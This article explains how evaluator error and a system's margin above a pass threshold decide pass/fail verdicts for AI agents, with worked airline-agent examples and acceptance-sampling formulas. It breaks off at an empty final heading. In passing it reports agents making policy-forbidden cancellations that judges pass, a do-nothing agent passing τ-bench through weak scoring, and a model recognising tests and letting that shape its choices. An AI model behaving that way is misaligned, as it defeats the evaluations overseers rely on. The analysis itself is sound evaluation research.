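# How a system's true margin above a pass threshold affects its tolerance to evaluator error

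## Pass thresholds, true compliance rates and evaluator mistakes

Developers often decide whether an AI system is fit for use by running it many times and comparing its success rate with a fixed threshold. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists readiness to deploy among the decisions that safety tests inform. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, combines each system's results into one overall grade so that nontechnical users can decide whether to release or buy the system. But the person or program scoring each run makes mistakes. Whether those mistakes change the result depends on how common they are and how far the system's true success rate is from the threshold.

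Take an airline that wants an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) to handle customer requests. The agent must follow the airline's written cancellation policy in at least 90% of test conversations. A second language model reads each conversation and marks it as a success or a failure. There are two candidates. Agent A really follows the policy 99% of the time and agent B 92% of the time, so both deserve to pass. Suppose the scoring model wrongly fails 5% of the conversations in which an agent followed the policy, and wrongly passes 10% of those in which it did not. Over 2,000 conversations the average result looks like this:

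| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that truly follow the policy | 1,980 (99%) | 1,840 (92%) |
| Of these, marked as successes | 1,881 | 1,748 |
| Violations marked as successes | 2 | 16 |
| All marked successes | 1,883 (94.15%) | 1,764 (88.2%) |
| Verdict at a 90% bar | Pass | Fail |

The scoring model has the same error rates for both agents, and its errors lower agent A's score by 4.85 points and agent B's by 3.8. Agent B fails despite the smaller drop because its true compliance rate is only two points above the pass threshold.

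### Terms

A trial is one scored attempt, here one conversation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, uses the word in much the same way and recommends several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. Each trial either meets the requirement or does not, whatever score it gets. The true compliance rate, p, is the share of trials that actually meet the requirement. The threshold or bar, t, is the rate a system must reach to pass, and the margin is the difference, m = p − t. Agent A has a margin of nine points and agent B has a margin of two. A system that should fail has a negative margin.

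The evaluator that scores the trials can be a person, a program or a language model acting as a judge. Language-model judges are cheap and handle open-ended output well, but their scores can vary between runs and, as Anthropic notes, they need calibration against human graders. An evaluator's false-fail rate, a, is the probability that it marks a compliant trial as a failure, and its false-pass rate, b, is the probability that it marks a non-compliant trial as a success. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses their complements, the judge's sensitivity (1 − a) and specificity (1 − b). If the true compliance rate is p, the measured pass rate is q = b + (1 − a − b)p, and it is q that is compared with the threshold.

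The false-pass rate b is a share of the incorrect cases and the false-fail rate a is a share of the correct ones, but published figures do not always use these denominators. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer-service episodes for an airline and a retailer and had a language-model judge score whether the agent had handled each task correctly. False passes made up 39.9% of all episodes and false fails 1.8%. Human labels put about 57% of the episodes as correct, which gives a b of roughly 92% and an a of roughly 3%, so the judge passed nearly every episode.

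One of Im's episodes closely resembles the example above. A customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids, the agent cancels the reservation anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the episode. Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes in a sample of 120 episodes. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up, and a judge built on the strongest model in the study passed 6.

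The true compliance rate can also be slightly uncertain. Im's two annotators, reading the same policy document, agreed in only 74% of episodes on whether the agent had complied, even after meeting to align their criteria. They settled the rest by discussion. A nine-point margin can absorb some disagreement over what counts as compliance, but a two-point margin may not.

### Two wrong verdicts

An evaluator can misjudge individual trials and still reach the right verdict on the system. It made 101 marking errors across Agent A's 2,000 conversations and still judged the agent correctly, but with 108 errors across Agent B's 2,000 conversations, it reached the wrong verdict.

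Evaluator error can make a bad system pass a test, as well as making a good one like Agent B fail. Suppose agent C follows the policy in only 85% of conversations, and a more lenient judge wrongly fails 2% of the compliant conversations but passes half of the violations. Agent C's measured compliance rate is then 90.8%, so it passes despite a true margin of minus five points.

Manufacturers have names for these two outcomes. JMP, which makes statistical software, defines the producer's risk as the probability of rejecting a batch of acceptable quality and the consumer's risk as the probability of accepting a batch that ought to go back. The names carry over to AI fairly well. A developer whose good system fails pays in delay and rework, though the people who would have used the system lose something too. When a bad system passes, the cost falls on its users, and on others who had no say in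 the test. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, set up certification with this asymmetry in mind. Their procedure caps the probability of certifying an unreliable model, because that could put an unsafe model into deployment, and then works out how often it will needlessly withhold a reliable one. (They call the first mistake a Type I error. In factory inspection Type I usually means rejecting the good batch, so the label alone does not tell a reader which mistake an author has in mind.)

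Making an evaluator less likely to pass violations can easily make it more likely to fail correct work. When Im gave the policy document to the judge built on the strongest model, the judge caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed most of the correct episodes.

### Where wrong verdicts come from

A perfect evaluator can still return the wrong verdict on a short test. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks. On a test of 50 correctly scored trials, agent B misses the 90% threshold by chance about one time in five, while agent A misses it about once in 90,000 tests. *AILuminate* distinguishes the chance variation that comes from sampling the prompts users might type from the variation in responses when the same prompt is run again. Running more trials on new prompts reduces both.

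Running more trials does not reduce evaluator error, and in the airline example it makes agent B more likely to fail. With the judge described at the start, agent B passes a 50-trial test about 45% of the time, because chance sometimes puts its measured score above the threshold. With 2,000 trials it passes less than 1% of the time, because the longer test gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong rate. Asking the same judge twice doesn't help either. Im's judge repeated its verdict on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's built-in scoring, which checks the final state of the database against the correct one, on only 56.2%.

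The third source of error is that the trials may not resemble real use. The true compliance rate p applies only to trials like those in the test, so an agent can have nine points of margin on the test and none in deployment. AILuminate, for example, uses single prompts written by contractors instead of long conversations, and its documentation warns that an expert attacker would draw out substantially more unsafe responses. A test can also understate compliance in real use. The starter tasks that Anthropic recommends are probably harder than everyday tasks because they come from real failures.

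Some models also notice that they are being tested. In 43% of the transcripts from automated audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states suggested that it thought it was being tested and let that shape a choice, according to company figures that cheema quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). How much this changes the model's behavior, and in which direction, is mostly unknown, which is cheema's complaint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, although some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the developer uses it internally. Even a flawless judge and unlimited trials would not narrow any of these gaps.

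### How much a margin might do

The example of the two airline agents suggests a weak and a strong claim about margins. The weak claim is that a wide margin makes a given amount of evaluator error harmless, so agent A still passes under a judge whose errors make agent B fail. The strong claim is that margin matters more than evaluator quality, and that a developer worried about wrong verdicts should usually improve the agent before the judge.

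No agent can comply more than 100% of the time, so a 90% threshold leaves at most ten points of margin, and some evaluators wrongly fail more than 10% of correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on the verifiers that score answers during model training, cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With that false-fail rate, a flawless agent would score 83.8% and fail. Regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it used to do, leave even less room, since Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on them.

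A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the margin compensated for the evaluator's errors. Lee and colleagues mention the extreme case of a judge that marks every response as correct. Such a judge passes both agent A and agent C.

The figures so far make the strong form of the claim harder to believe. Agent B passes with the original judge if its true compliance rate rises from 92% to 94.2%. It also passes if its rate stays at 92% and the judge's false-fail rate falls from 5% to 3%. Both changes are about two percentage points, and which is easier to make will depend on the agent and the judge.

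There is good evidence for seeing the evaluator as the main problem. MLCommons found that evaluator error was the largest source of error in its AILuminate grades. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked language-model judges of adversarial attacks against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. On policy compliance, which is what the airline cares about, none of Im's four evaluators agreed with the human labels more often than a rule that answers "compliant" every time.

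A judge's error rates can also change with the system under test. In a worked example in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new version of a system is truly two points better than the old one, but the judge is three points less likely to recognize the new version's successes, so the measured result is a loss of a quarter of a point. Two points is a small gap, so a defender of the weak form can accept the example, but a developer who had measured the judge's error rates on the old version would not have known that they had changed. Stronger judges reduce such problems without removing them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model switched its preference in 32% of cases when two answers swapped places, while the stronger models did so in 12% to 15%.

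A more basic objection is that nobody observes a margin directly. A developer who claims the margin is wide enough to ignore the judge's errors has usually estimated it from that same judge's verdicts. Avoiding this circularity requires trusted labels on at least some of the trials.

### Three theories that bear on the question

Manufacturers use acceptance sampling, which accounts for chance, to accept or reject a batch of goods based on a sample. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that a plan sets how many items to inspect and how many defects to tolerate, and that an operating characteristic curve shows the probability of acceptance for every true share of defects. If the items are trials, the same curve shows how long a test must be for an agent with a given margin. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* recommends these curves for weighing the expense of testing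 against the risks to both sides.

Signal detection theory treats an evaluator's ability to tell compliant trials from non-compliant ones separately from the choice of where to draw the line between them. AILuminate's evaluators have an adjustable line, and moving it to reduce the number of safe responses marked as unsafe increases the number of unsafe responses marked as safe, and vice versa.

Research on learning from noisy labels treats an evaluator's marks as true labels with errors introduced, and tries to correct for those errors. Feng and colleagues apply this idea to pass/fail certification. They estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels, then move the pass threshold to the score that judge would give a system exactly at the original threshold, with an allowance for uncertainty. If the airline knew its judge's error rates exactly, the corrected threshold would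 be 86.5% before any allowance for uncertainty, and agent B's score of 88.2% would be above it.

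## How evaluator errors shift the measured pass rate

As the number of trials grows, a system's score converges to its measured pass rate, q. Any difference between q and the true compliance rate, p, comes from evaluator error. With unlimited trials, only this difference can produce a wrong verdict, and a short formula gives the amount of evaluator error that a margin can tolerate.

### The four outcomes of a trial

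An agent either complies or does not, and the evaluator marks the trial as a success or a failure. That makes four outcomes, with these shares of all trials:

- The agent complies and the evaluator marks a success: p(1 − a).
- The agent complies and the evaluator marks a failure: pa.
- The agent commits a violation and the evaluator marks a success: (1 − p)b.
- The agent commits a violation and the evaluator marks a failure: (1 − p)(1 − b).

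The score counts only the marked successes, so q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b. Multiplying out gives p − ap + b − bp, and collecting the terms in p gives

q = b + (1 − a − b)p = b + Jp.

For agent B, with a = 5% and b = 10%, the formula gives 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.92 = 0.882, which is the 88.2% in the airline table. Plotted against p, the formula is a straight line from b, the score of a system that never complies, to 1 − a, the score of one that always complies.

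Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect blood test. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, warn that many published studies report the share of people who test positive as if it were the share who have the disease. The usual correction is to solve the formula for p, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* does.

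The formula concerns averages, so it holds even when an evaluator's mistakes cluster. But a and b must be the error rates on this system's own trials, which may differ from the rates measured on another system.

### Smaller differences and a fixed point

Because the slope of the line is J, the gap between two systems' scores is J times the gap between their true rates. Agents A and B have true rates seven points apart and scores 5.95 points apart. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) calls a judge a "linear filter" for this reason and recommends choosing judges by J when the aim is to compare models. The lenient judge in Im's experiment had a J of about 0.04, so it would reduce a true gap of 50 points to about two.

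If J is positive and the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, the better system still gets the higher score. At J = 0 every system scores b, and Feng and colleagues exclude such judges because their marks carry no information. A negative J reverses the order, but swapping the judge's two labels restores it. The order can also reverse with a positive J if the error rates differ between the systems, as happened with biology answers in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

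The error in the score is q − p = b − (a + b)p, which is zero when p = b/(a + b). A system at this fixed point gets an accurate score, a system above it scores too low, and a system below it scores too high. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a = 10% and b = 30%, whose fixed point is 75%. For the airline's judge, it is 66.7%. Agent A's true pass rate is further above that point than agent B's, so the judge's errors lower agent A's score more.

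When the true pass rate is near the fixed point, the measured rate can be accurate even if the evaluator makes many mistakes. When Im ran the strongest judge without the policy document, it wrongly passed 13.1% of all episodes and wrongly failed 13.2%. These errors canceled, so the judge's overall pass rate was almost exactly the true rate of about 57%. But the judge had passed about 30% of the incorrect episodes (b) and failed about 23% of the correct ones (a). With the same error rates, a flawless agent would score about 77%. A developer who checks only that the judge's average matches the human average on a mixed sample could easily miss these errors.

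### How much error a margin can absorb

A system passes an uncorrected bar when b + (1 − a − b)p is at least t. Moving t to the left-hand side and the error terms to the right gives the condition in terms of the margin:

m ≥ ap − b(1 − p).

The term ap is the share of all trials that the evaluator wrongly fails, and b(1 − p) is the share that it wrongly passes. The margin has to cover the difference. Agent B loses 4.6 points to false fails and regains 0.8 from false passes, so its net loss is 3.8 points, which is more than its two-point margin.

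If the evaluator never passes a violation, b is zero and the system passes as long as a is at most m/p. If both error rates equal the same number e, the condition becomes e ≤ m/(2p − 1), provided p is above one half. At a 90% bar the limits are:

| True compliance rate | Margin | Highest false-fail rate, with no false passes | Highest error rate, with both rates equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 2 points | 2.2% | 2.4% |
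| 95% | 5 points | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 9 points | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 10 points | 10% | 10% |

In each row, the tolerable error is close to the margin. This supports the weak claim that when the pass threshold is high, each extra point of margin allows roughly one more point of evaluator error.

The two columns are so similar because false passes have little effect when most trials are compliant. If an agent complies in 95 of 100 trials, the evaluator can wrongly fail up to 95 trials but wrongly pass at most five. A false-fail rate of 10% therefore lowers the agent's measured pass rate by 9.5 percentage points, while a false-pass rate of 10% raises it by half a point.

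Agent B would pass under a worse judge. If the airline's judge kept its false-fail rate of 5% but passed 33% of violations instead of 10%, agent B would score just over 90%. The verdict would be right, but only because the false passes offset enough of the false fails.

The formula also shows how improving the agent compares with improving the evaluator. Raising true compliance by one point raises the score by J points, while cutting the false-fail rate by one point raises it by p points. For agent B, J is 0.85 and p is 0.92, so cutting the judge's false-fail rate raises the score slightly more. This advantage grows as the judge gets worse, because at a low J much of any real improvement in the agent doesn't show up in the score, and this counts against the strong claim.

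### The ceiling for a perfect system

A perfect system commits no violations, so false passes cannot raise its score, while false fails lower it to 1 − a. It therefore passes only if a is at most 1 − t, which is 10% for a 90% threshold and 5% for a 95% threshold. When J is positive, a perfect system has the highest possible score, so no system can pass if a exceeds this limit.

Human evaluators' error rates can exceed these limits too. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organization METR asked four open-source maintainers to review code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real programming issues. As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, without being told which changes were human-written. They approved about 68% of the human-written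 changes. If the original merge decisions were right, the false-fail rate was about 32%, and an agent that always wrote mergeable code would score about 68%.

METR therefore divided each agent's approval rate by 68%, so that a raw score of 34% became 50%. This is the measured-rate formula solved for p, assuming b is zero. If the maintainers also wrongly approved some changes, the adjusted scores are somewhat too high. The 32% may include disagreement about standards as well as mistakes. The maintainers had no automated checks to consult, and they rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably close calls.

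Automated tests make both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject correct code because they require details missing from the instructions, while others check too little and accept incomplete fixes. Over eight months, the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. According to the formula, overly strict tests lower a model's score more as the model improves, because it submits more correct code for them to reject, while tests that check too little raise its score less. A high score therefore does not show that the strict tests are harmless. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones, so the broken tasks do not cap scores at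 70%.

### The effective bar

Solving the passing condition for p gives the true compliance rate that a system really needs:

p ≥ (t − b)/J.

The right-hand side is the effective bar. If both error rates are 5%, a nominal bar of 90% becomes an effective bar of 0.85/0.90, or about 94.4%. For the airline's judge, the effective bar is about 94.1%. The gap between a system's measured pass rate and the nominal bar, q − t, equals J times the gap between its true pass rate and the effective bar. Agent B fails because its true pass rate, though two points above the nominal bar, is about two points below the effective bar.

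The effective bar varies widely across published error rates. The first four rows of the next table cover evaluators that judged whether an agent handled an airline or retail task correctly. Their error rates come from Im's figures, converted to shares of the correct and incorrect episodes. One of these evaluators is a rule that checks only whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change. The last two rows cover judges that Collot and colleagues tested on safety violations. "Out of reach" means the effective bar is above 100%.

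| Evaluator | a | b | J | Score of a flawless system | Effective bar when t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient language-model judge | 3% | 92% | 0.04 | 97% | None: every system passes |
| Strongest judge, without the policy | 23% | 30% | 0.46 | 77% | Out of reach |
| Benchmark's built-in scoring | 20% | 16% | 0.64 | 80% | Out of reach |
| Rule that checks for a database change | 3% | 50% | 0.47 | 97% | 86% |
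| First safety judge | 15% | 24% | 0.61 | 85% | Out of reach |
| Second safety judge | 8% | 43% | 0.49 | 92% | 96% |

The first four rows are rough estimates because they rest on 120 labeled episodes from agents that succeeded only a little more than half the time. An evaluator may well make different mistakes on a much better agent's work. Even so, the bars would still differ from one another if these estimates were off by a few points. Three of the six evaluators would fail a flawless system, and one would pass a system that never succeeded.

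The two safety judges also show that J is a poor basis for choosing a judge when the bar is uncorrected. Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge because its higher J makes it better at telling models apart. But no system can reach a 90% bar under that judge, while a system with a true compliance rate of 96% can under the second. Both judges were too strict on the researchers' own set of 1,000 responses, of which 91.7% were free of violations. The first judge passed 80.4% and the second 88.4%. A developer who knows a and b can correct the bar and benefit from the higher J. Without a correction, the false-fail rate matters more than J.

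An evaluator's fixed point, b/(a + b), determines whether the effective bar is higher or lower than the nominal bar, t. If the fixed point is below t, the effective bar is above t, and the only possible wrong verdict is failing a good system. A fixed point above t lowers the effective bar, so the only possible wrong verdict is passing a bad system. For a 90% bar, the fixed point equals t when b = 9a, because a system exactly at the bar has nine compliant trials for every violation. The airline's judge has a b only twice its a, so it raises the effective bar. The judge that passed agent C had a b 25 times its a, which lowered the effective bar to about 83%.

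### Systems below the bar

The condition m ≥ ap − b(1 − p) also applies to systems that should fail. Their margin is negative, so they pass only if false passes outnumber false fails by enough to close the gap. Distance from the bar therefore protects against wrong passes as well as wrong failures. If the evaluator never fails compliant trials, it wrongly passes a system once b reaches (t − p)/(1 − p). At a 90% bar, it would have to accept at least 50% of violations to pass a system with a true rate of 80%, 33% to pass agent C at 85%, and about 9% to pass a system at 89%.

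The protection is stronger for systems below the bar, because an evaluator can raise a score only by passing violations, and most trials contain none. With a 90% bar, a false-fail rate of 5.3% is enough to fail a system five points above it, but passing a system five points below it takes a false-pass rate of 33%, or more if there are also false fails. If the two error rates are equal and below one half, no system below the bar can pass.

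Many evaluators accept violations often enough that an uncorrected high bar is not a cautious choice, even though ordinary mistakes would delay good systems far more often than they let bad ones through. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that judges of agents handling real customer transactions detected about 20% of problems. If that figure applied to single trials, b would be about 80%, and with no false fails any system that complied at least half the time would clear a 90% bar. The study measured detection across patterns of failure, so the figure may not carry over exactly. Its firmer conclusion is that a developer can learn very little about how many problems there are from a judge that reports almost none.

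A false-pass rate also depends on how a system fails. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined τ-bench, another benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, which scores agents mainly on the final state of the database. Some customers ask for refunds that the policy forbids, and the agent is supposed to look up the booking and refuse. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database correct, so it passes, while an agent that wrongly granted the refund would fail. The do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones.

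### Why more trials do not help

A longer test only estimates the same wrong rate more precisely, as agent B's case showed. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a = 10% and b = 30% scoring a test of 1,000 trials. They repeated the test 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates and drew a 95% confidence interval around each raw score. At all but a few of those rates, the interval almost never contained the true rate. More trials would have made the problem worse, since a narrower interval around the wrong value is even less likely to include the true one.

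Judging the same trials repeatedly helps only if the mistakes vary from one reading to the next. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested a small model on judging pairs of answers. Its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with a majority vote of three and 48.2% with a majority vote of five, because the votes tended to repeat the same errors. In the extreme case, the do-nothing agent on τ-bench keeps its 38% pass rate however many times the tasks run, because the scoring makes the same mistake on the same tasks every time.

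## How the margin sets the number of trials a test needs

With unlimited trials, every system above the effective bar would pass and every system below it would fail. Real tests have limited time and money, so chance also affects the verdict. Acceptance sampling gives the number of trials needed to keep the effect of chance small, based on the system's margin and the evaluator.

### Sampling plans and their two quality levels

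Under a sampling plan, a buyer inspects n random items from a lot, or batch, and accepts the lot if at most c of them are defective, where c is the acceptance number. In a test of an AI system, the items are trials, the defects are violations, and accepting the lot means passing the system. A 50-trial test with a 90% bar is a plan with n = 50 and c = 5.

If violations occur independently, each with probability 1 − p, their number follows a binomial distribution. The probability that the system passes is then

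P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)^i p^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to c,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. Plotted against p, this is the operating characteristic curve. An endless test with a perfect evaluator would give a vertical step at the bar. A short test gives a gradual slope, and a system on the slope can pass or fail by luck.

Buyers and sellers therefore agree on an acceptable quality level, at which a lot should nearly always pass, and a rejectable level, at which it should nearly always fail. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the customary producer's risk (failing a lot at the acceptable level) as 5% and the customary consumer's risk (passing a lot at the rejectable level) as 10%. A sampling plan offers no such assurance for lots between the two levels, and at some quality level in that range it passes half the lots.

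A test needs many more trials when the acceptable and rejectable levels are closer together. In one of the chapter's examples, a buyer inspects a lot of 500 items with a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%. If the acceptable level is 95% good items and the rejectable level is 85%, the buyer needs a sample of 51. If the rejectable level rises to 92%, the buyer needs 226, nearly half the lot. An AI test usually has no fixed lot, and without one the second plan would need roughly 400 trials.

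A pass threshold for an AI system fits this scheme if the tester treats the threshold as the rejectable level, so that a system exactly at the threshold rarely passes. The acceptable level is then the true compliance rate of the system the tester hopes to pass, and the gap between the two levels is that system's margin.

### What inspection errors do to the curve

The standard plans assume that the inspector makes no mistakes. By the early 1970s, quality engineers were studying what happens when inspectors do make mistakes. They mainly used the apparent fraction defective, which is the expected share of items that the inspector marks as defective (1 − q in the notation used here). Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, substituted this figure for the true share of defects in the binomial formula.

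Some statisticians questioned that substitution. A sample contains a random number of violations, and the evaluator catches a random share of them and wrongly fails a random share of the compliant trials. The total number of trials it fails is the sum of two binomial counts whose sizes are random, so it is not obviously binomial.

Before anyone knows whether a trial is compliant, the evaluator has a probability of 1 − q of marking it as a failure. The other trials do not change that probability, so the number of marked failures in n trials is binomial. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, compared the long calculation with the short one numerically and found virtually no difference.

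The argument requires the trials to be independent, which a later section questions, and the lot to be much larger than the sample. Samuel Kotz and Norman Johnson worked out the exact distributions for small lots. Their *Incomplete and False Identification Distributions* (1981) separates "incomplete identification", in which the inspector misses defects (b here), from "false identification", in which the inspector rejects good items (a here). They later applied the distinction to two-stage plans, in which the buyer takes a second sample if the first is inconclusive.

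Kotz, Johnson and Rodriguez (1983), in *Inspection Errors in Link Sampling*, give figures for one such plan. The buyer inspects 20 items from a lot of 100, accepts the lot if at most one looks defective, and rejects it if more than five do. Otherwise the buyer inspects 40 more and accepts the lot if at most five of the 60 look defective. The probabilities of acceptance are:

| False-fail rate (a) | False-pass rate (b) | Lot with 95% good items | Lot with 90% good items |
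|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 53% |
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 66% |
| 0 | 25% | 100% | 82% |
| 10% | 0 | 22% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| 10% | 25% | 30% | 15% |

A perfect inspector always accepts the better lot, because it contains only five defects and the plan tolerates five. An inspector who wrongly rejects 10% of good items accepts that lot 22% of the time. Missed defects matter less for the better lot, but they raise the worse lot's chance of acceptance from 53% to as much as 82%.

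Very small false-fail rates can matter too. Khan and Duffuaa use an example published in 1973, in which a buyer inspects 150 items and accepts the lot if at most five look defective. By their formula, a lot with 98% good items passes 92% of the time under perfect inspection. If the inspector misses 15% of defects, the pass rate rises to 96%. If the inspector instead rejects 1% of good items, the pass rate falls from 92% to 71%.

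According to Maisano and colleagues, inspection errors flatten the operating characteristic curve, so that a plan accepts more bad lots and rejects more good ones than its designers expected. The errors replace p with b + Jp, which shrinks the curve's slope in proportion to J and also moves its middle from the nominal bar toward the effective bar. In the table, false fails move the curve far enough to hide the flattening, so the plan rejects more of both good and bad lots.

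A tester who knows the error rates can undo the move by changing the acceptance number, but only more trials or a better evaluator can make up for the flattening. Khan and Duffuaa recommend measuring inspectors' errors in designed experiments and building the average error into the plan. A 1974 Virginia Tech dissertation, *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors*, had already examined the expected cost of using a plan designed for perfect inspection when inspectors make errors.

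### How many trials a corrected test needs

Suppose the airline knows its judge's error rates exactly. (Uncertainty about them makes the test longer, as a later section explains.) The corrected bar is then q₀ = b + Jt, the average score of a system at the nominal bar. The agent's expected score is q₁ = b + Jp, so the gap is Jm.

The airline must fit a pass mark into that gap. The score on an n-trial test varies around its expected value q with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). To pass a system exactly at the bar no more than 5% of the time, the airline must put the pass mark at least 1.645 standard deviations above q₀. To pass the agent at least 80% of the time, which statisticians call a power of 80%, it must put the pass mark at least 0.842 standard deviations below q₁. The gap has room for both distances if

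n ≥ [(1.645√(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 0.842√(q₁(1 − q₁))) / (Jm)]².

With a 90% bar and a judge whose error rates are both 5%, J = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.86. Agent A, with a true rate of 99%, has an expected score of 0.941, which is 0.081 above q₀, and the formula gives about 90 trials. Agent B, with a true rate of 92%, has an expected score of 0.878. That is only 0.018 above q₀, so the airline needs about 2,200 trials. With a perfect judge, it would need about 40 trials for Agent A and 1,300 for Agent B.

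The formula uses a normal approximation, which can be poor when failures are rare. Exact binomial calculations confirm three of the four figures. With the imperfect judge, agent A needs 91 trials and agent B about 2,200, and with the perfect judge, agent B needs just under 1,300. The fourth figure differs because the number of failures allowed must be a whole number. With the perfect judge, agent A needs 46 trials with one failure allowed, because the only shorter option, 29 trials with none allowed, would fail agent A a quarter of the time.

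The next table applies the formula to the airline's original judge and to two of the evaluators that Im tested on customer-service tasks.

| Evaluator | a | b | J | Trials for agent A (margin 9 points) | Trials for agent B (margin 2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 1,300 |
| Both error rates 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.90 | 90 | 2,200 |
| The airline's judge | 5% | 10% | 0.85 | 100 | 2,400 |
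| Benchmark's built-in scoring | 20% | 16% | 0.64 | 340 | 7,300 |
| Strongest judge, without the policy | 23% | 30% | 0.46 | 700 | about 15,000 |

With the last two evaluators, agent A cannot reach an uncorrected 90% bar, but it can pass in a few hundred trials if the airline uses the evaluator's known error rates to correct the bar. The evaluator's mistakes then make the test longer but no longer bias the verdict.

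### Why the margin usually matters more

The formula multiplies margin by discrimination, so halving either one roughly quadruples the number of trials a test needs.

Reading the formula as 1/(Jm)² alone slightly understates the evaluator's importance, because errors also tend to pull a high score toward 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Going from a perfect judge to one with 5% error rates makes agent B's test 1.7 times as long and agent A's 2.2 times as long, whereas the change in J alone would make each only 1.23 times as long.

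The margin usually has more influence because it varies more between systems. With a 90% bar and 5% error rates, a flawless agent needs about 70 trials, while an agent at 91% needs about 9,000. The four imperfect evaluators in the table differ in J by a factor of two, which changes the number of trials by a factor of seven or eight at most.

A developer also gains more from improving the agent when the margin is small. If agent B's true rate rises from 92% to 93%, its test shrinks from about 2,200 trials to about 960. Cutting the judge's false-fail rate by a point would save fewer than 200 trials, and the test would still need 1,300 with a perfect judge. The extra point increases agent B's margin by half, whereas making the judge perfect increases J by only a ninth. This supports the strong claim better than the results for the uncorrected bar, where cutting the false-fail rate by a point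 helped slightly more than raising compliance by a point.

For agent A, by contrast, a perfect judge would shorten the test more than a perfect true rate would. Raising the agent's true rate to 100% would cut the test from 90 trials to 70, while a perfect judge would cut it to about 40. A very bad evaluator can also outweigh a wide margin. Even for agent A, a corrected test with Im's lenient judge (J of about 0.04) would take between 10,000 and 20,000 trials, and an error of one point in the estimate of a or b could double or halve that number.

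A plan designed for a wide margin also often fails systems with narrow ones. The exact 91-trial plan for agent A allows seven marked failures. Agent A passes it 83% of the time, but agent B passes only 12% of the time, even though the airline has corrected the bar and agent B's true rate is above it. Allowing only seven failures in 91 trials in effect requires a true compliance rate of about 97%. The extra seven points are a guard band against chance. The 2,200-trial plan needs a guard band of only about a point and a half.

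### Tests that stop early

A developer has to guess the margin to choose n, because the test that would measure it hasn't been run yet. Two-stage plans make the guess less important because testing ends early when the first results are clear.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two ways to inspect a lot of 1,000 items. The single-stage plan always inspects 134 items and accepts the lot if at most three are defective. The two-stage plan starts with 88 items, accepts the lot if at most one is defective, and rejects it if four or more are. Otherwise it inspects another 88 and accepts the lot if at most four of the 176 are defective. Both plans accept a lot with 5% defects about 8% of the time.

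How many inspections the second plan saves depends on the lot's defect rate. By the chapter's formula, a lot with no defects takes 88 inspections and a lot with 1% defects takes about 106 on average. A lot with 3% defects, which falls between the acceptable and rejectable levels, takes about 131, so the plan saves the buyer almost no inspections. An AI developer could expect the same pattern, with short tests for agents like A and long ones for agents near the pass threshold. The method suits language-model judges better than laboratory tests or human review, because the judges return results quickly.

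The second stage can also use a better inspector. *Effects of False and Incomplete Identification of Defective Items* (Kotz and Johnson, 1984) describes how to account for the cost of improving inspection only when the first grading is inconclusive. For example, the airline could use its language-model judge first and pay human reviewers only if the result were close. Each stage would need its own values of a and b.

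Link sampling, the method in the 1983 report, saves trials in a riskier way. When the first sample is inconclusive, the buyer adds results from the lots produced just before and after. With perfect inspection, a lot of 100 items with 10% defects has a 54% chance of acceptance if its neighbors are equally good. If 15% of the neighbors' items are defective, the same lot's chance falls to 40%. A developer who pooled test results from successive versions of an agent would face the same problem, especially if an update had changed how the agent behaves.

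### A parallel from exam theory

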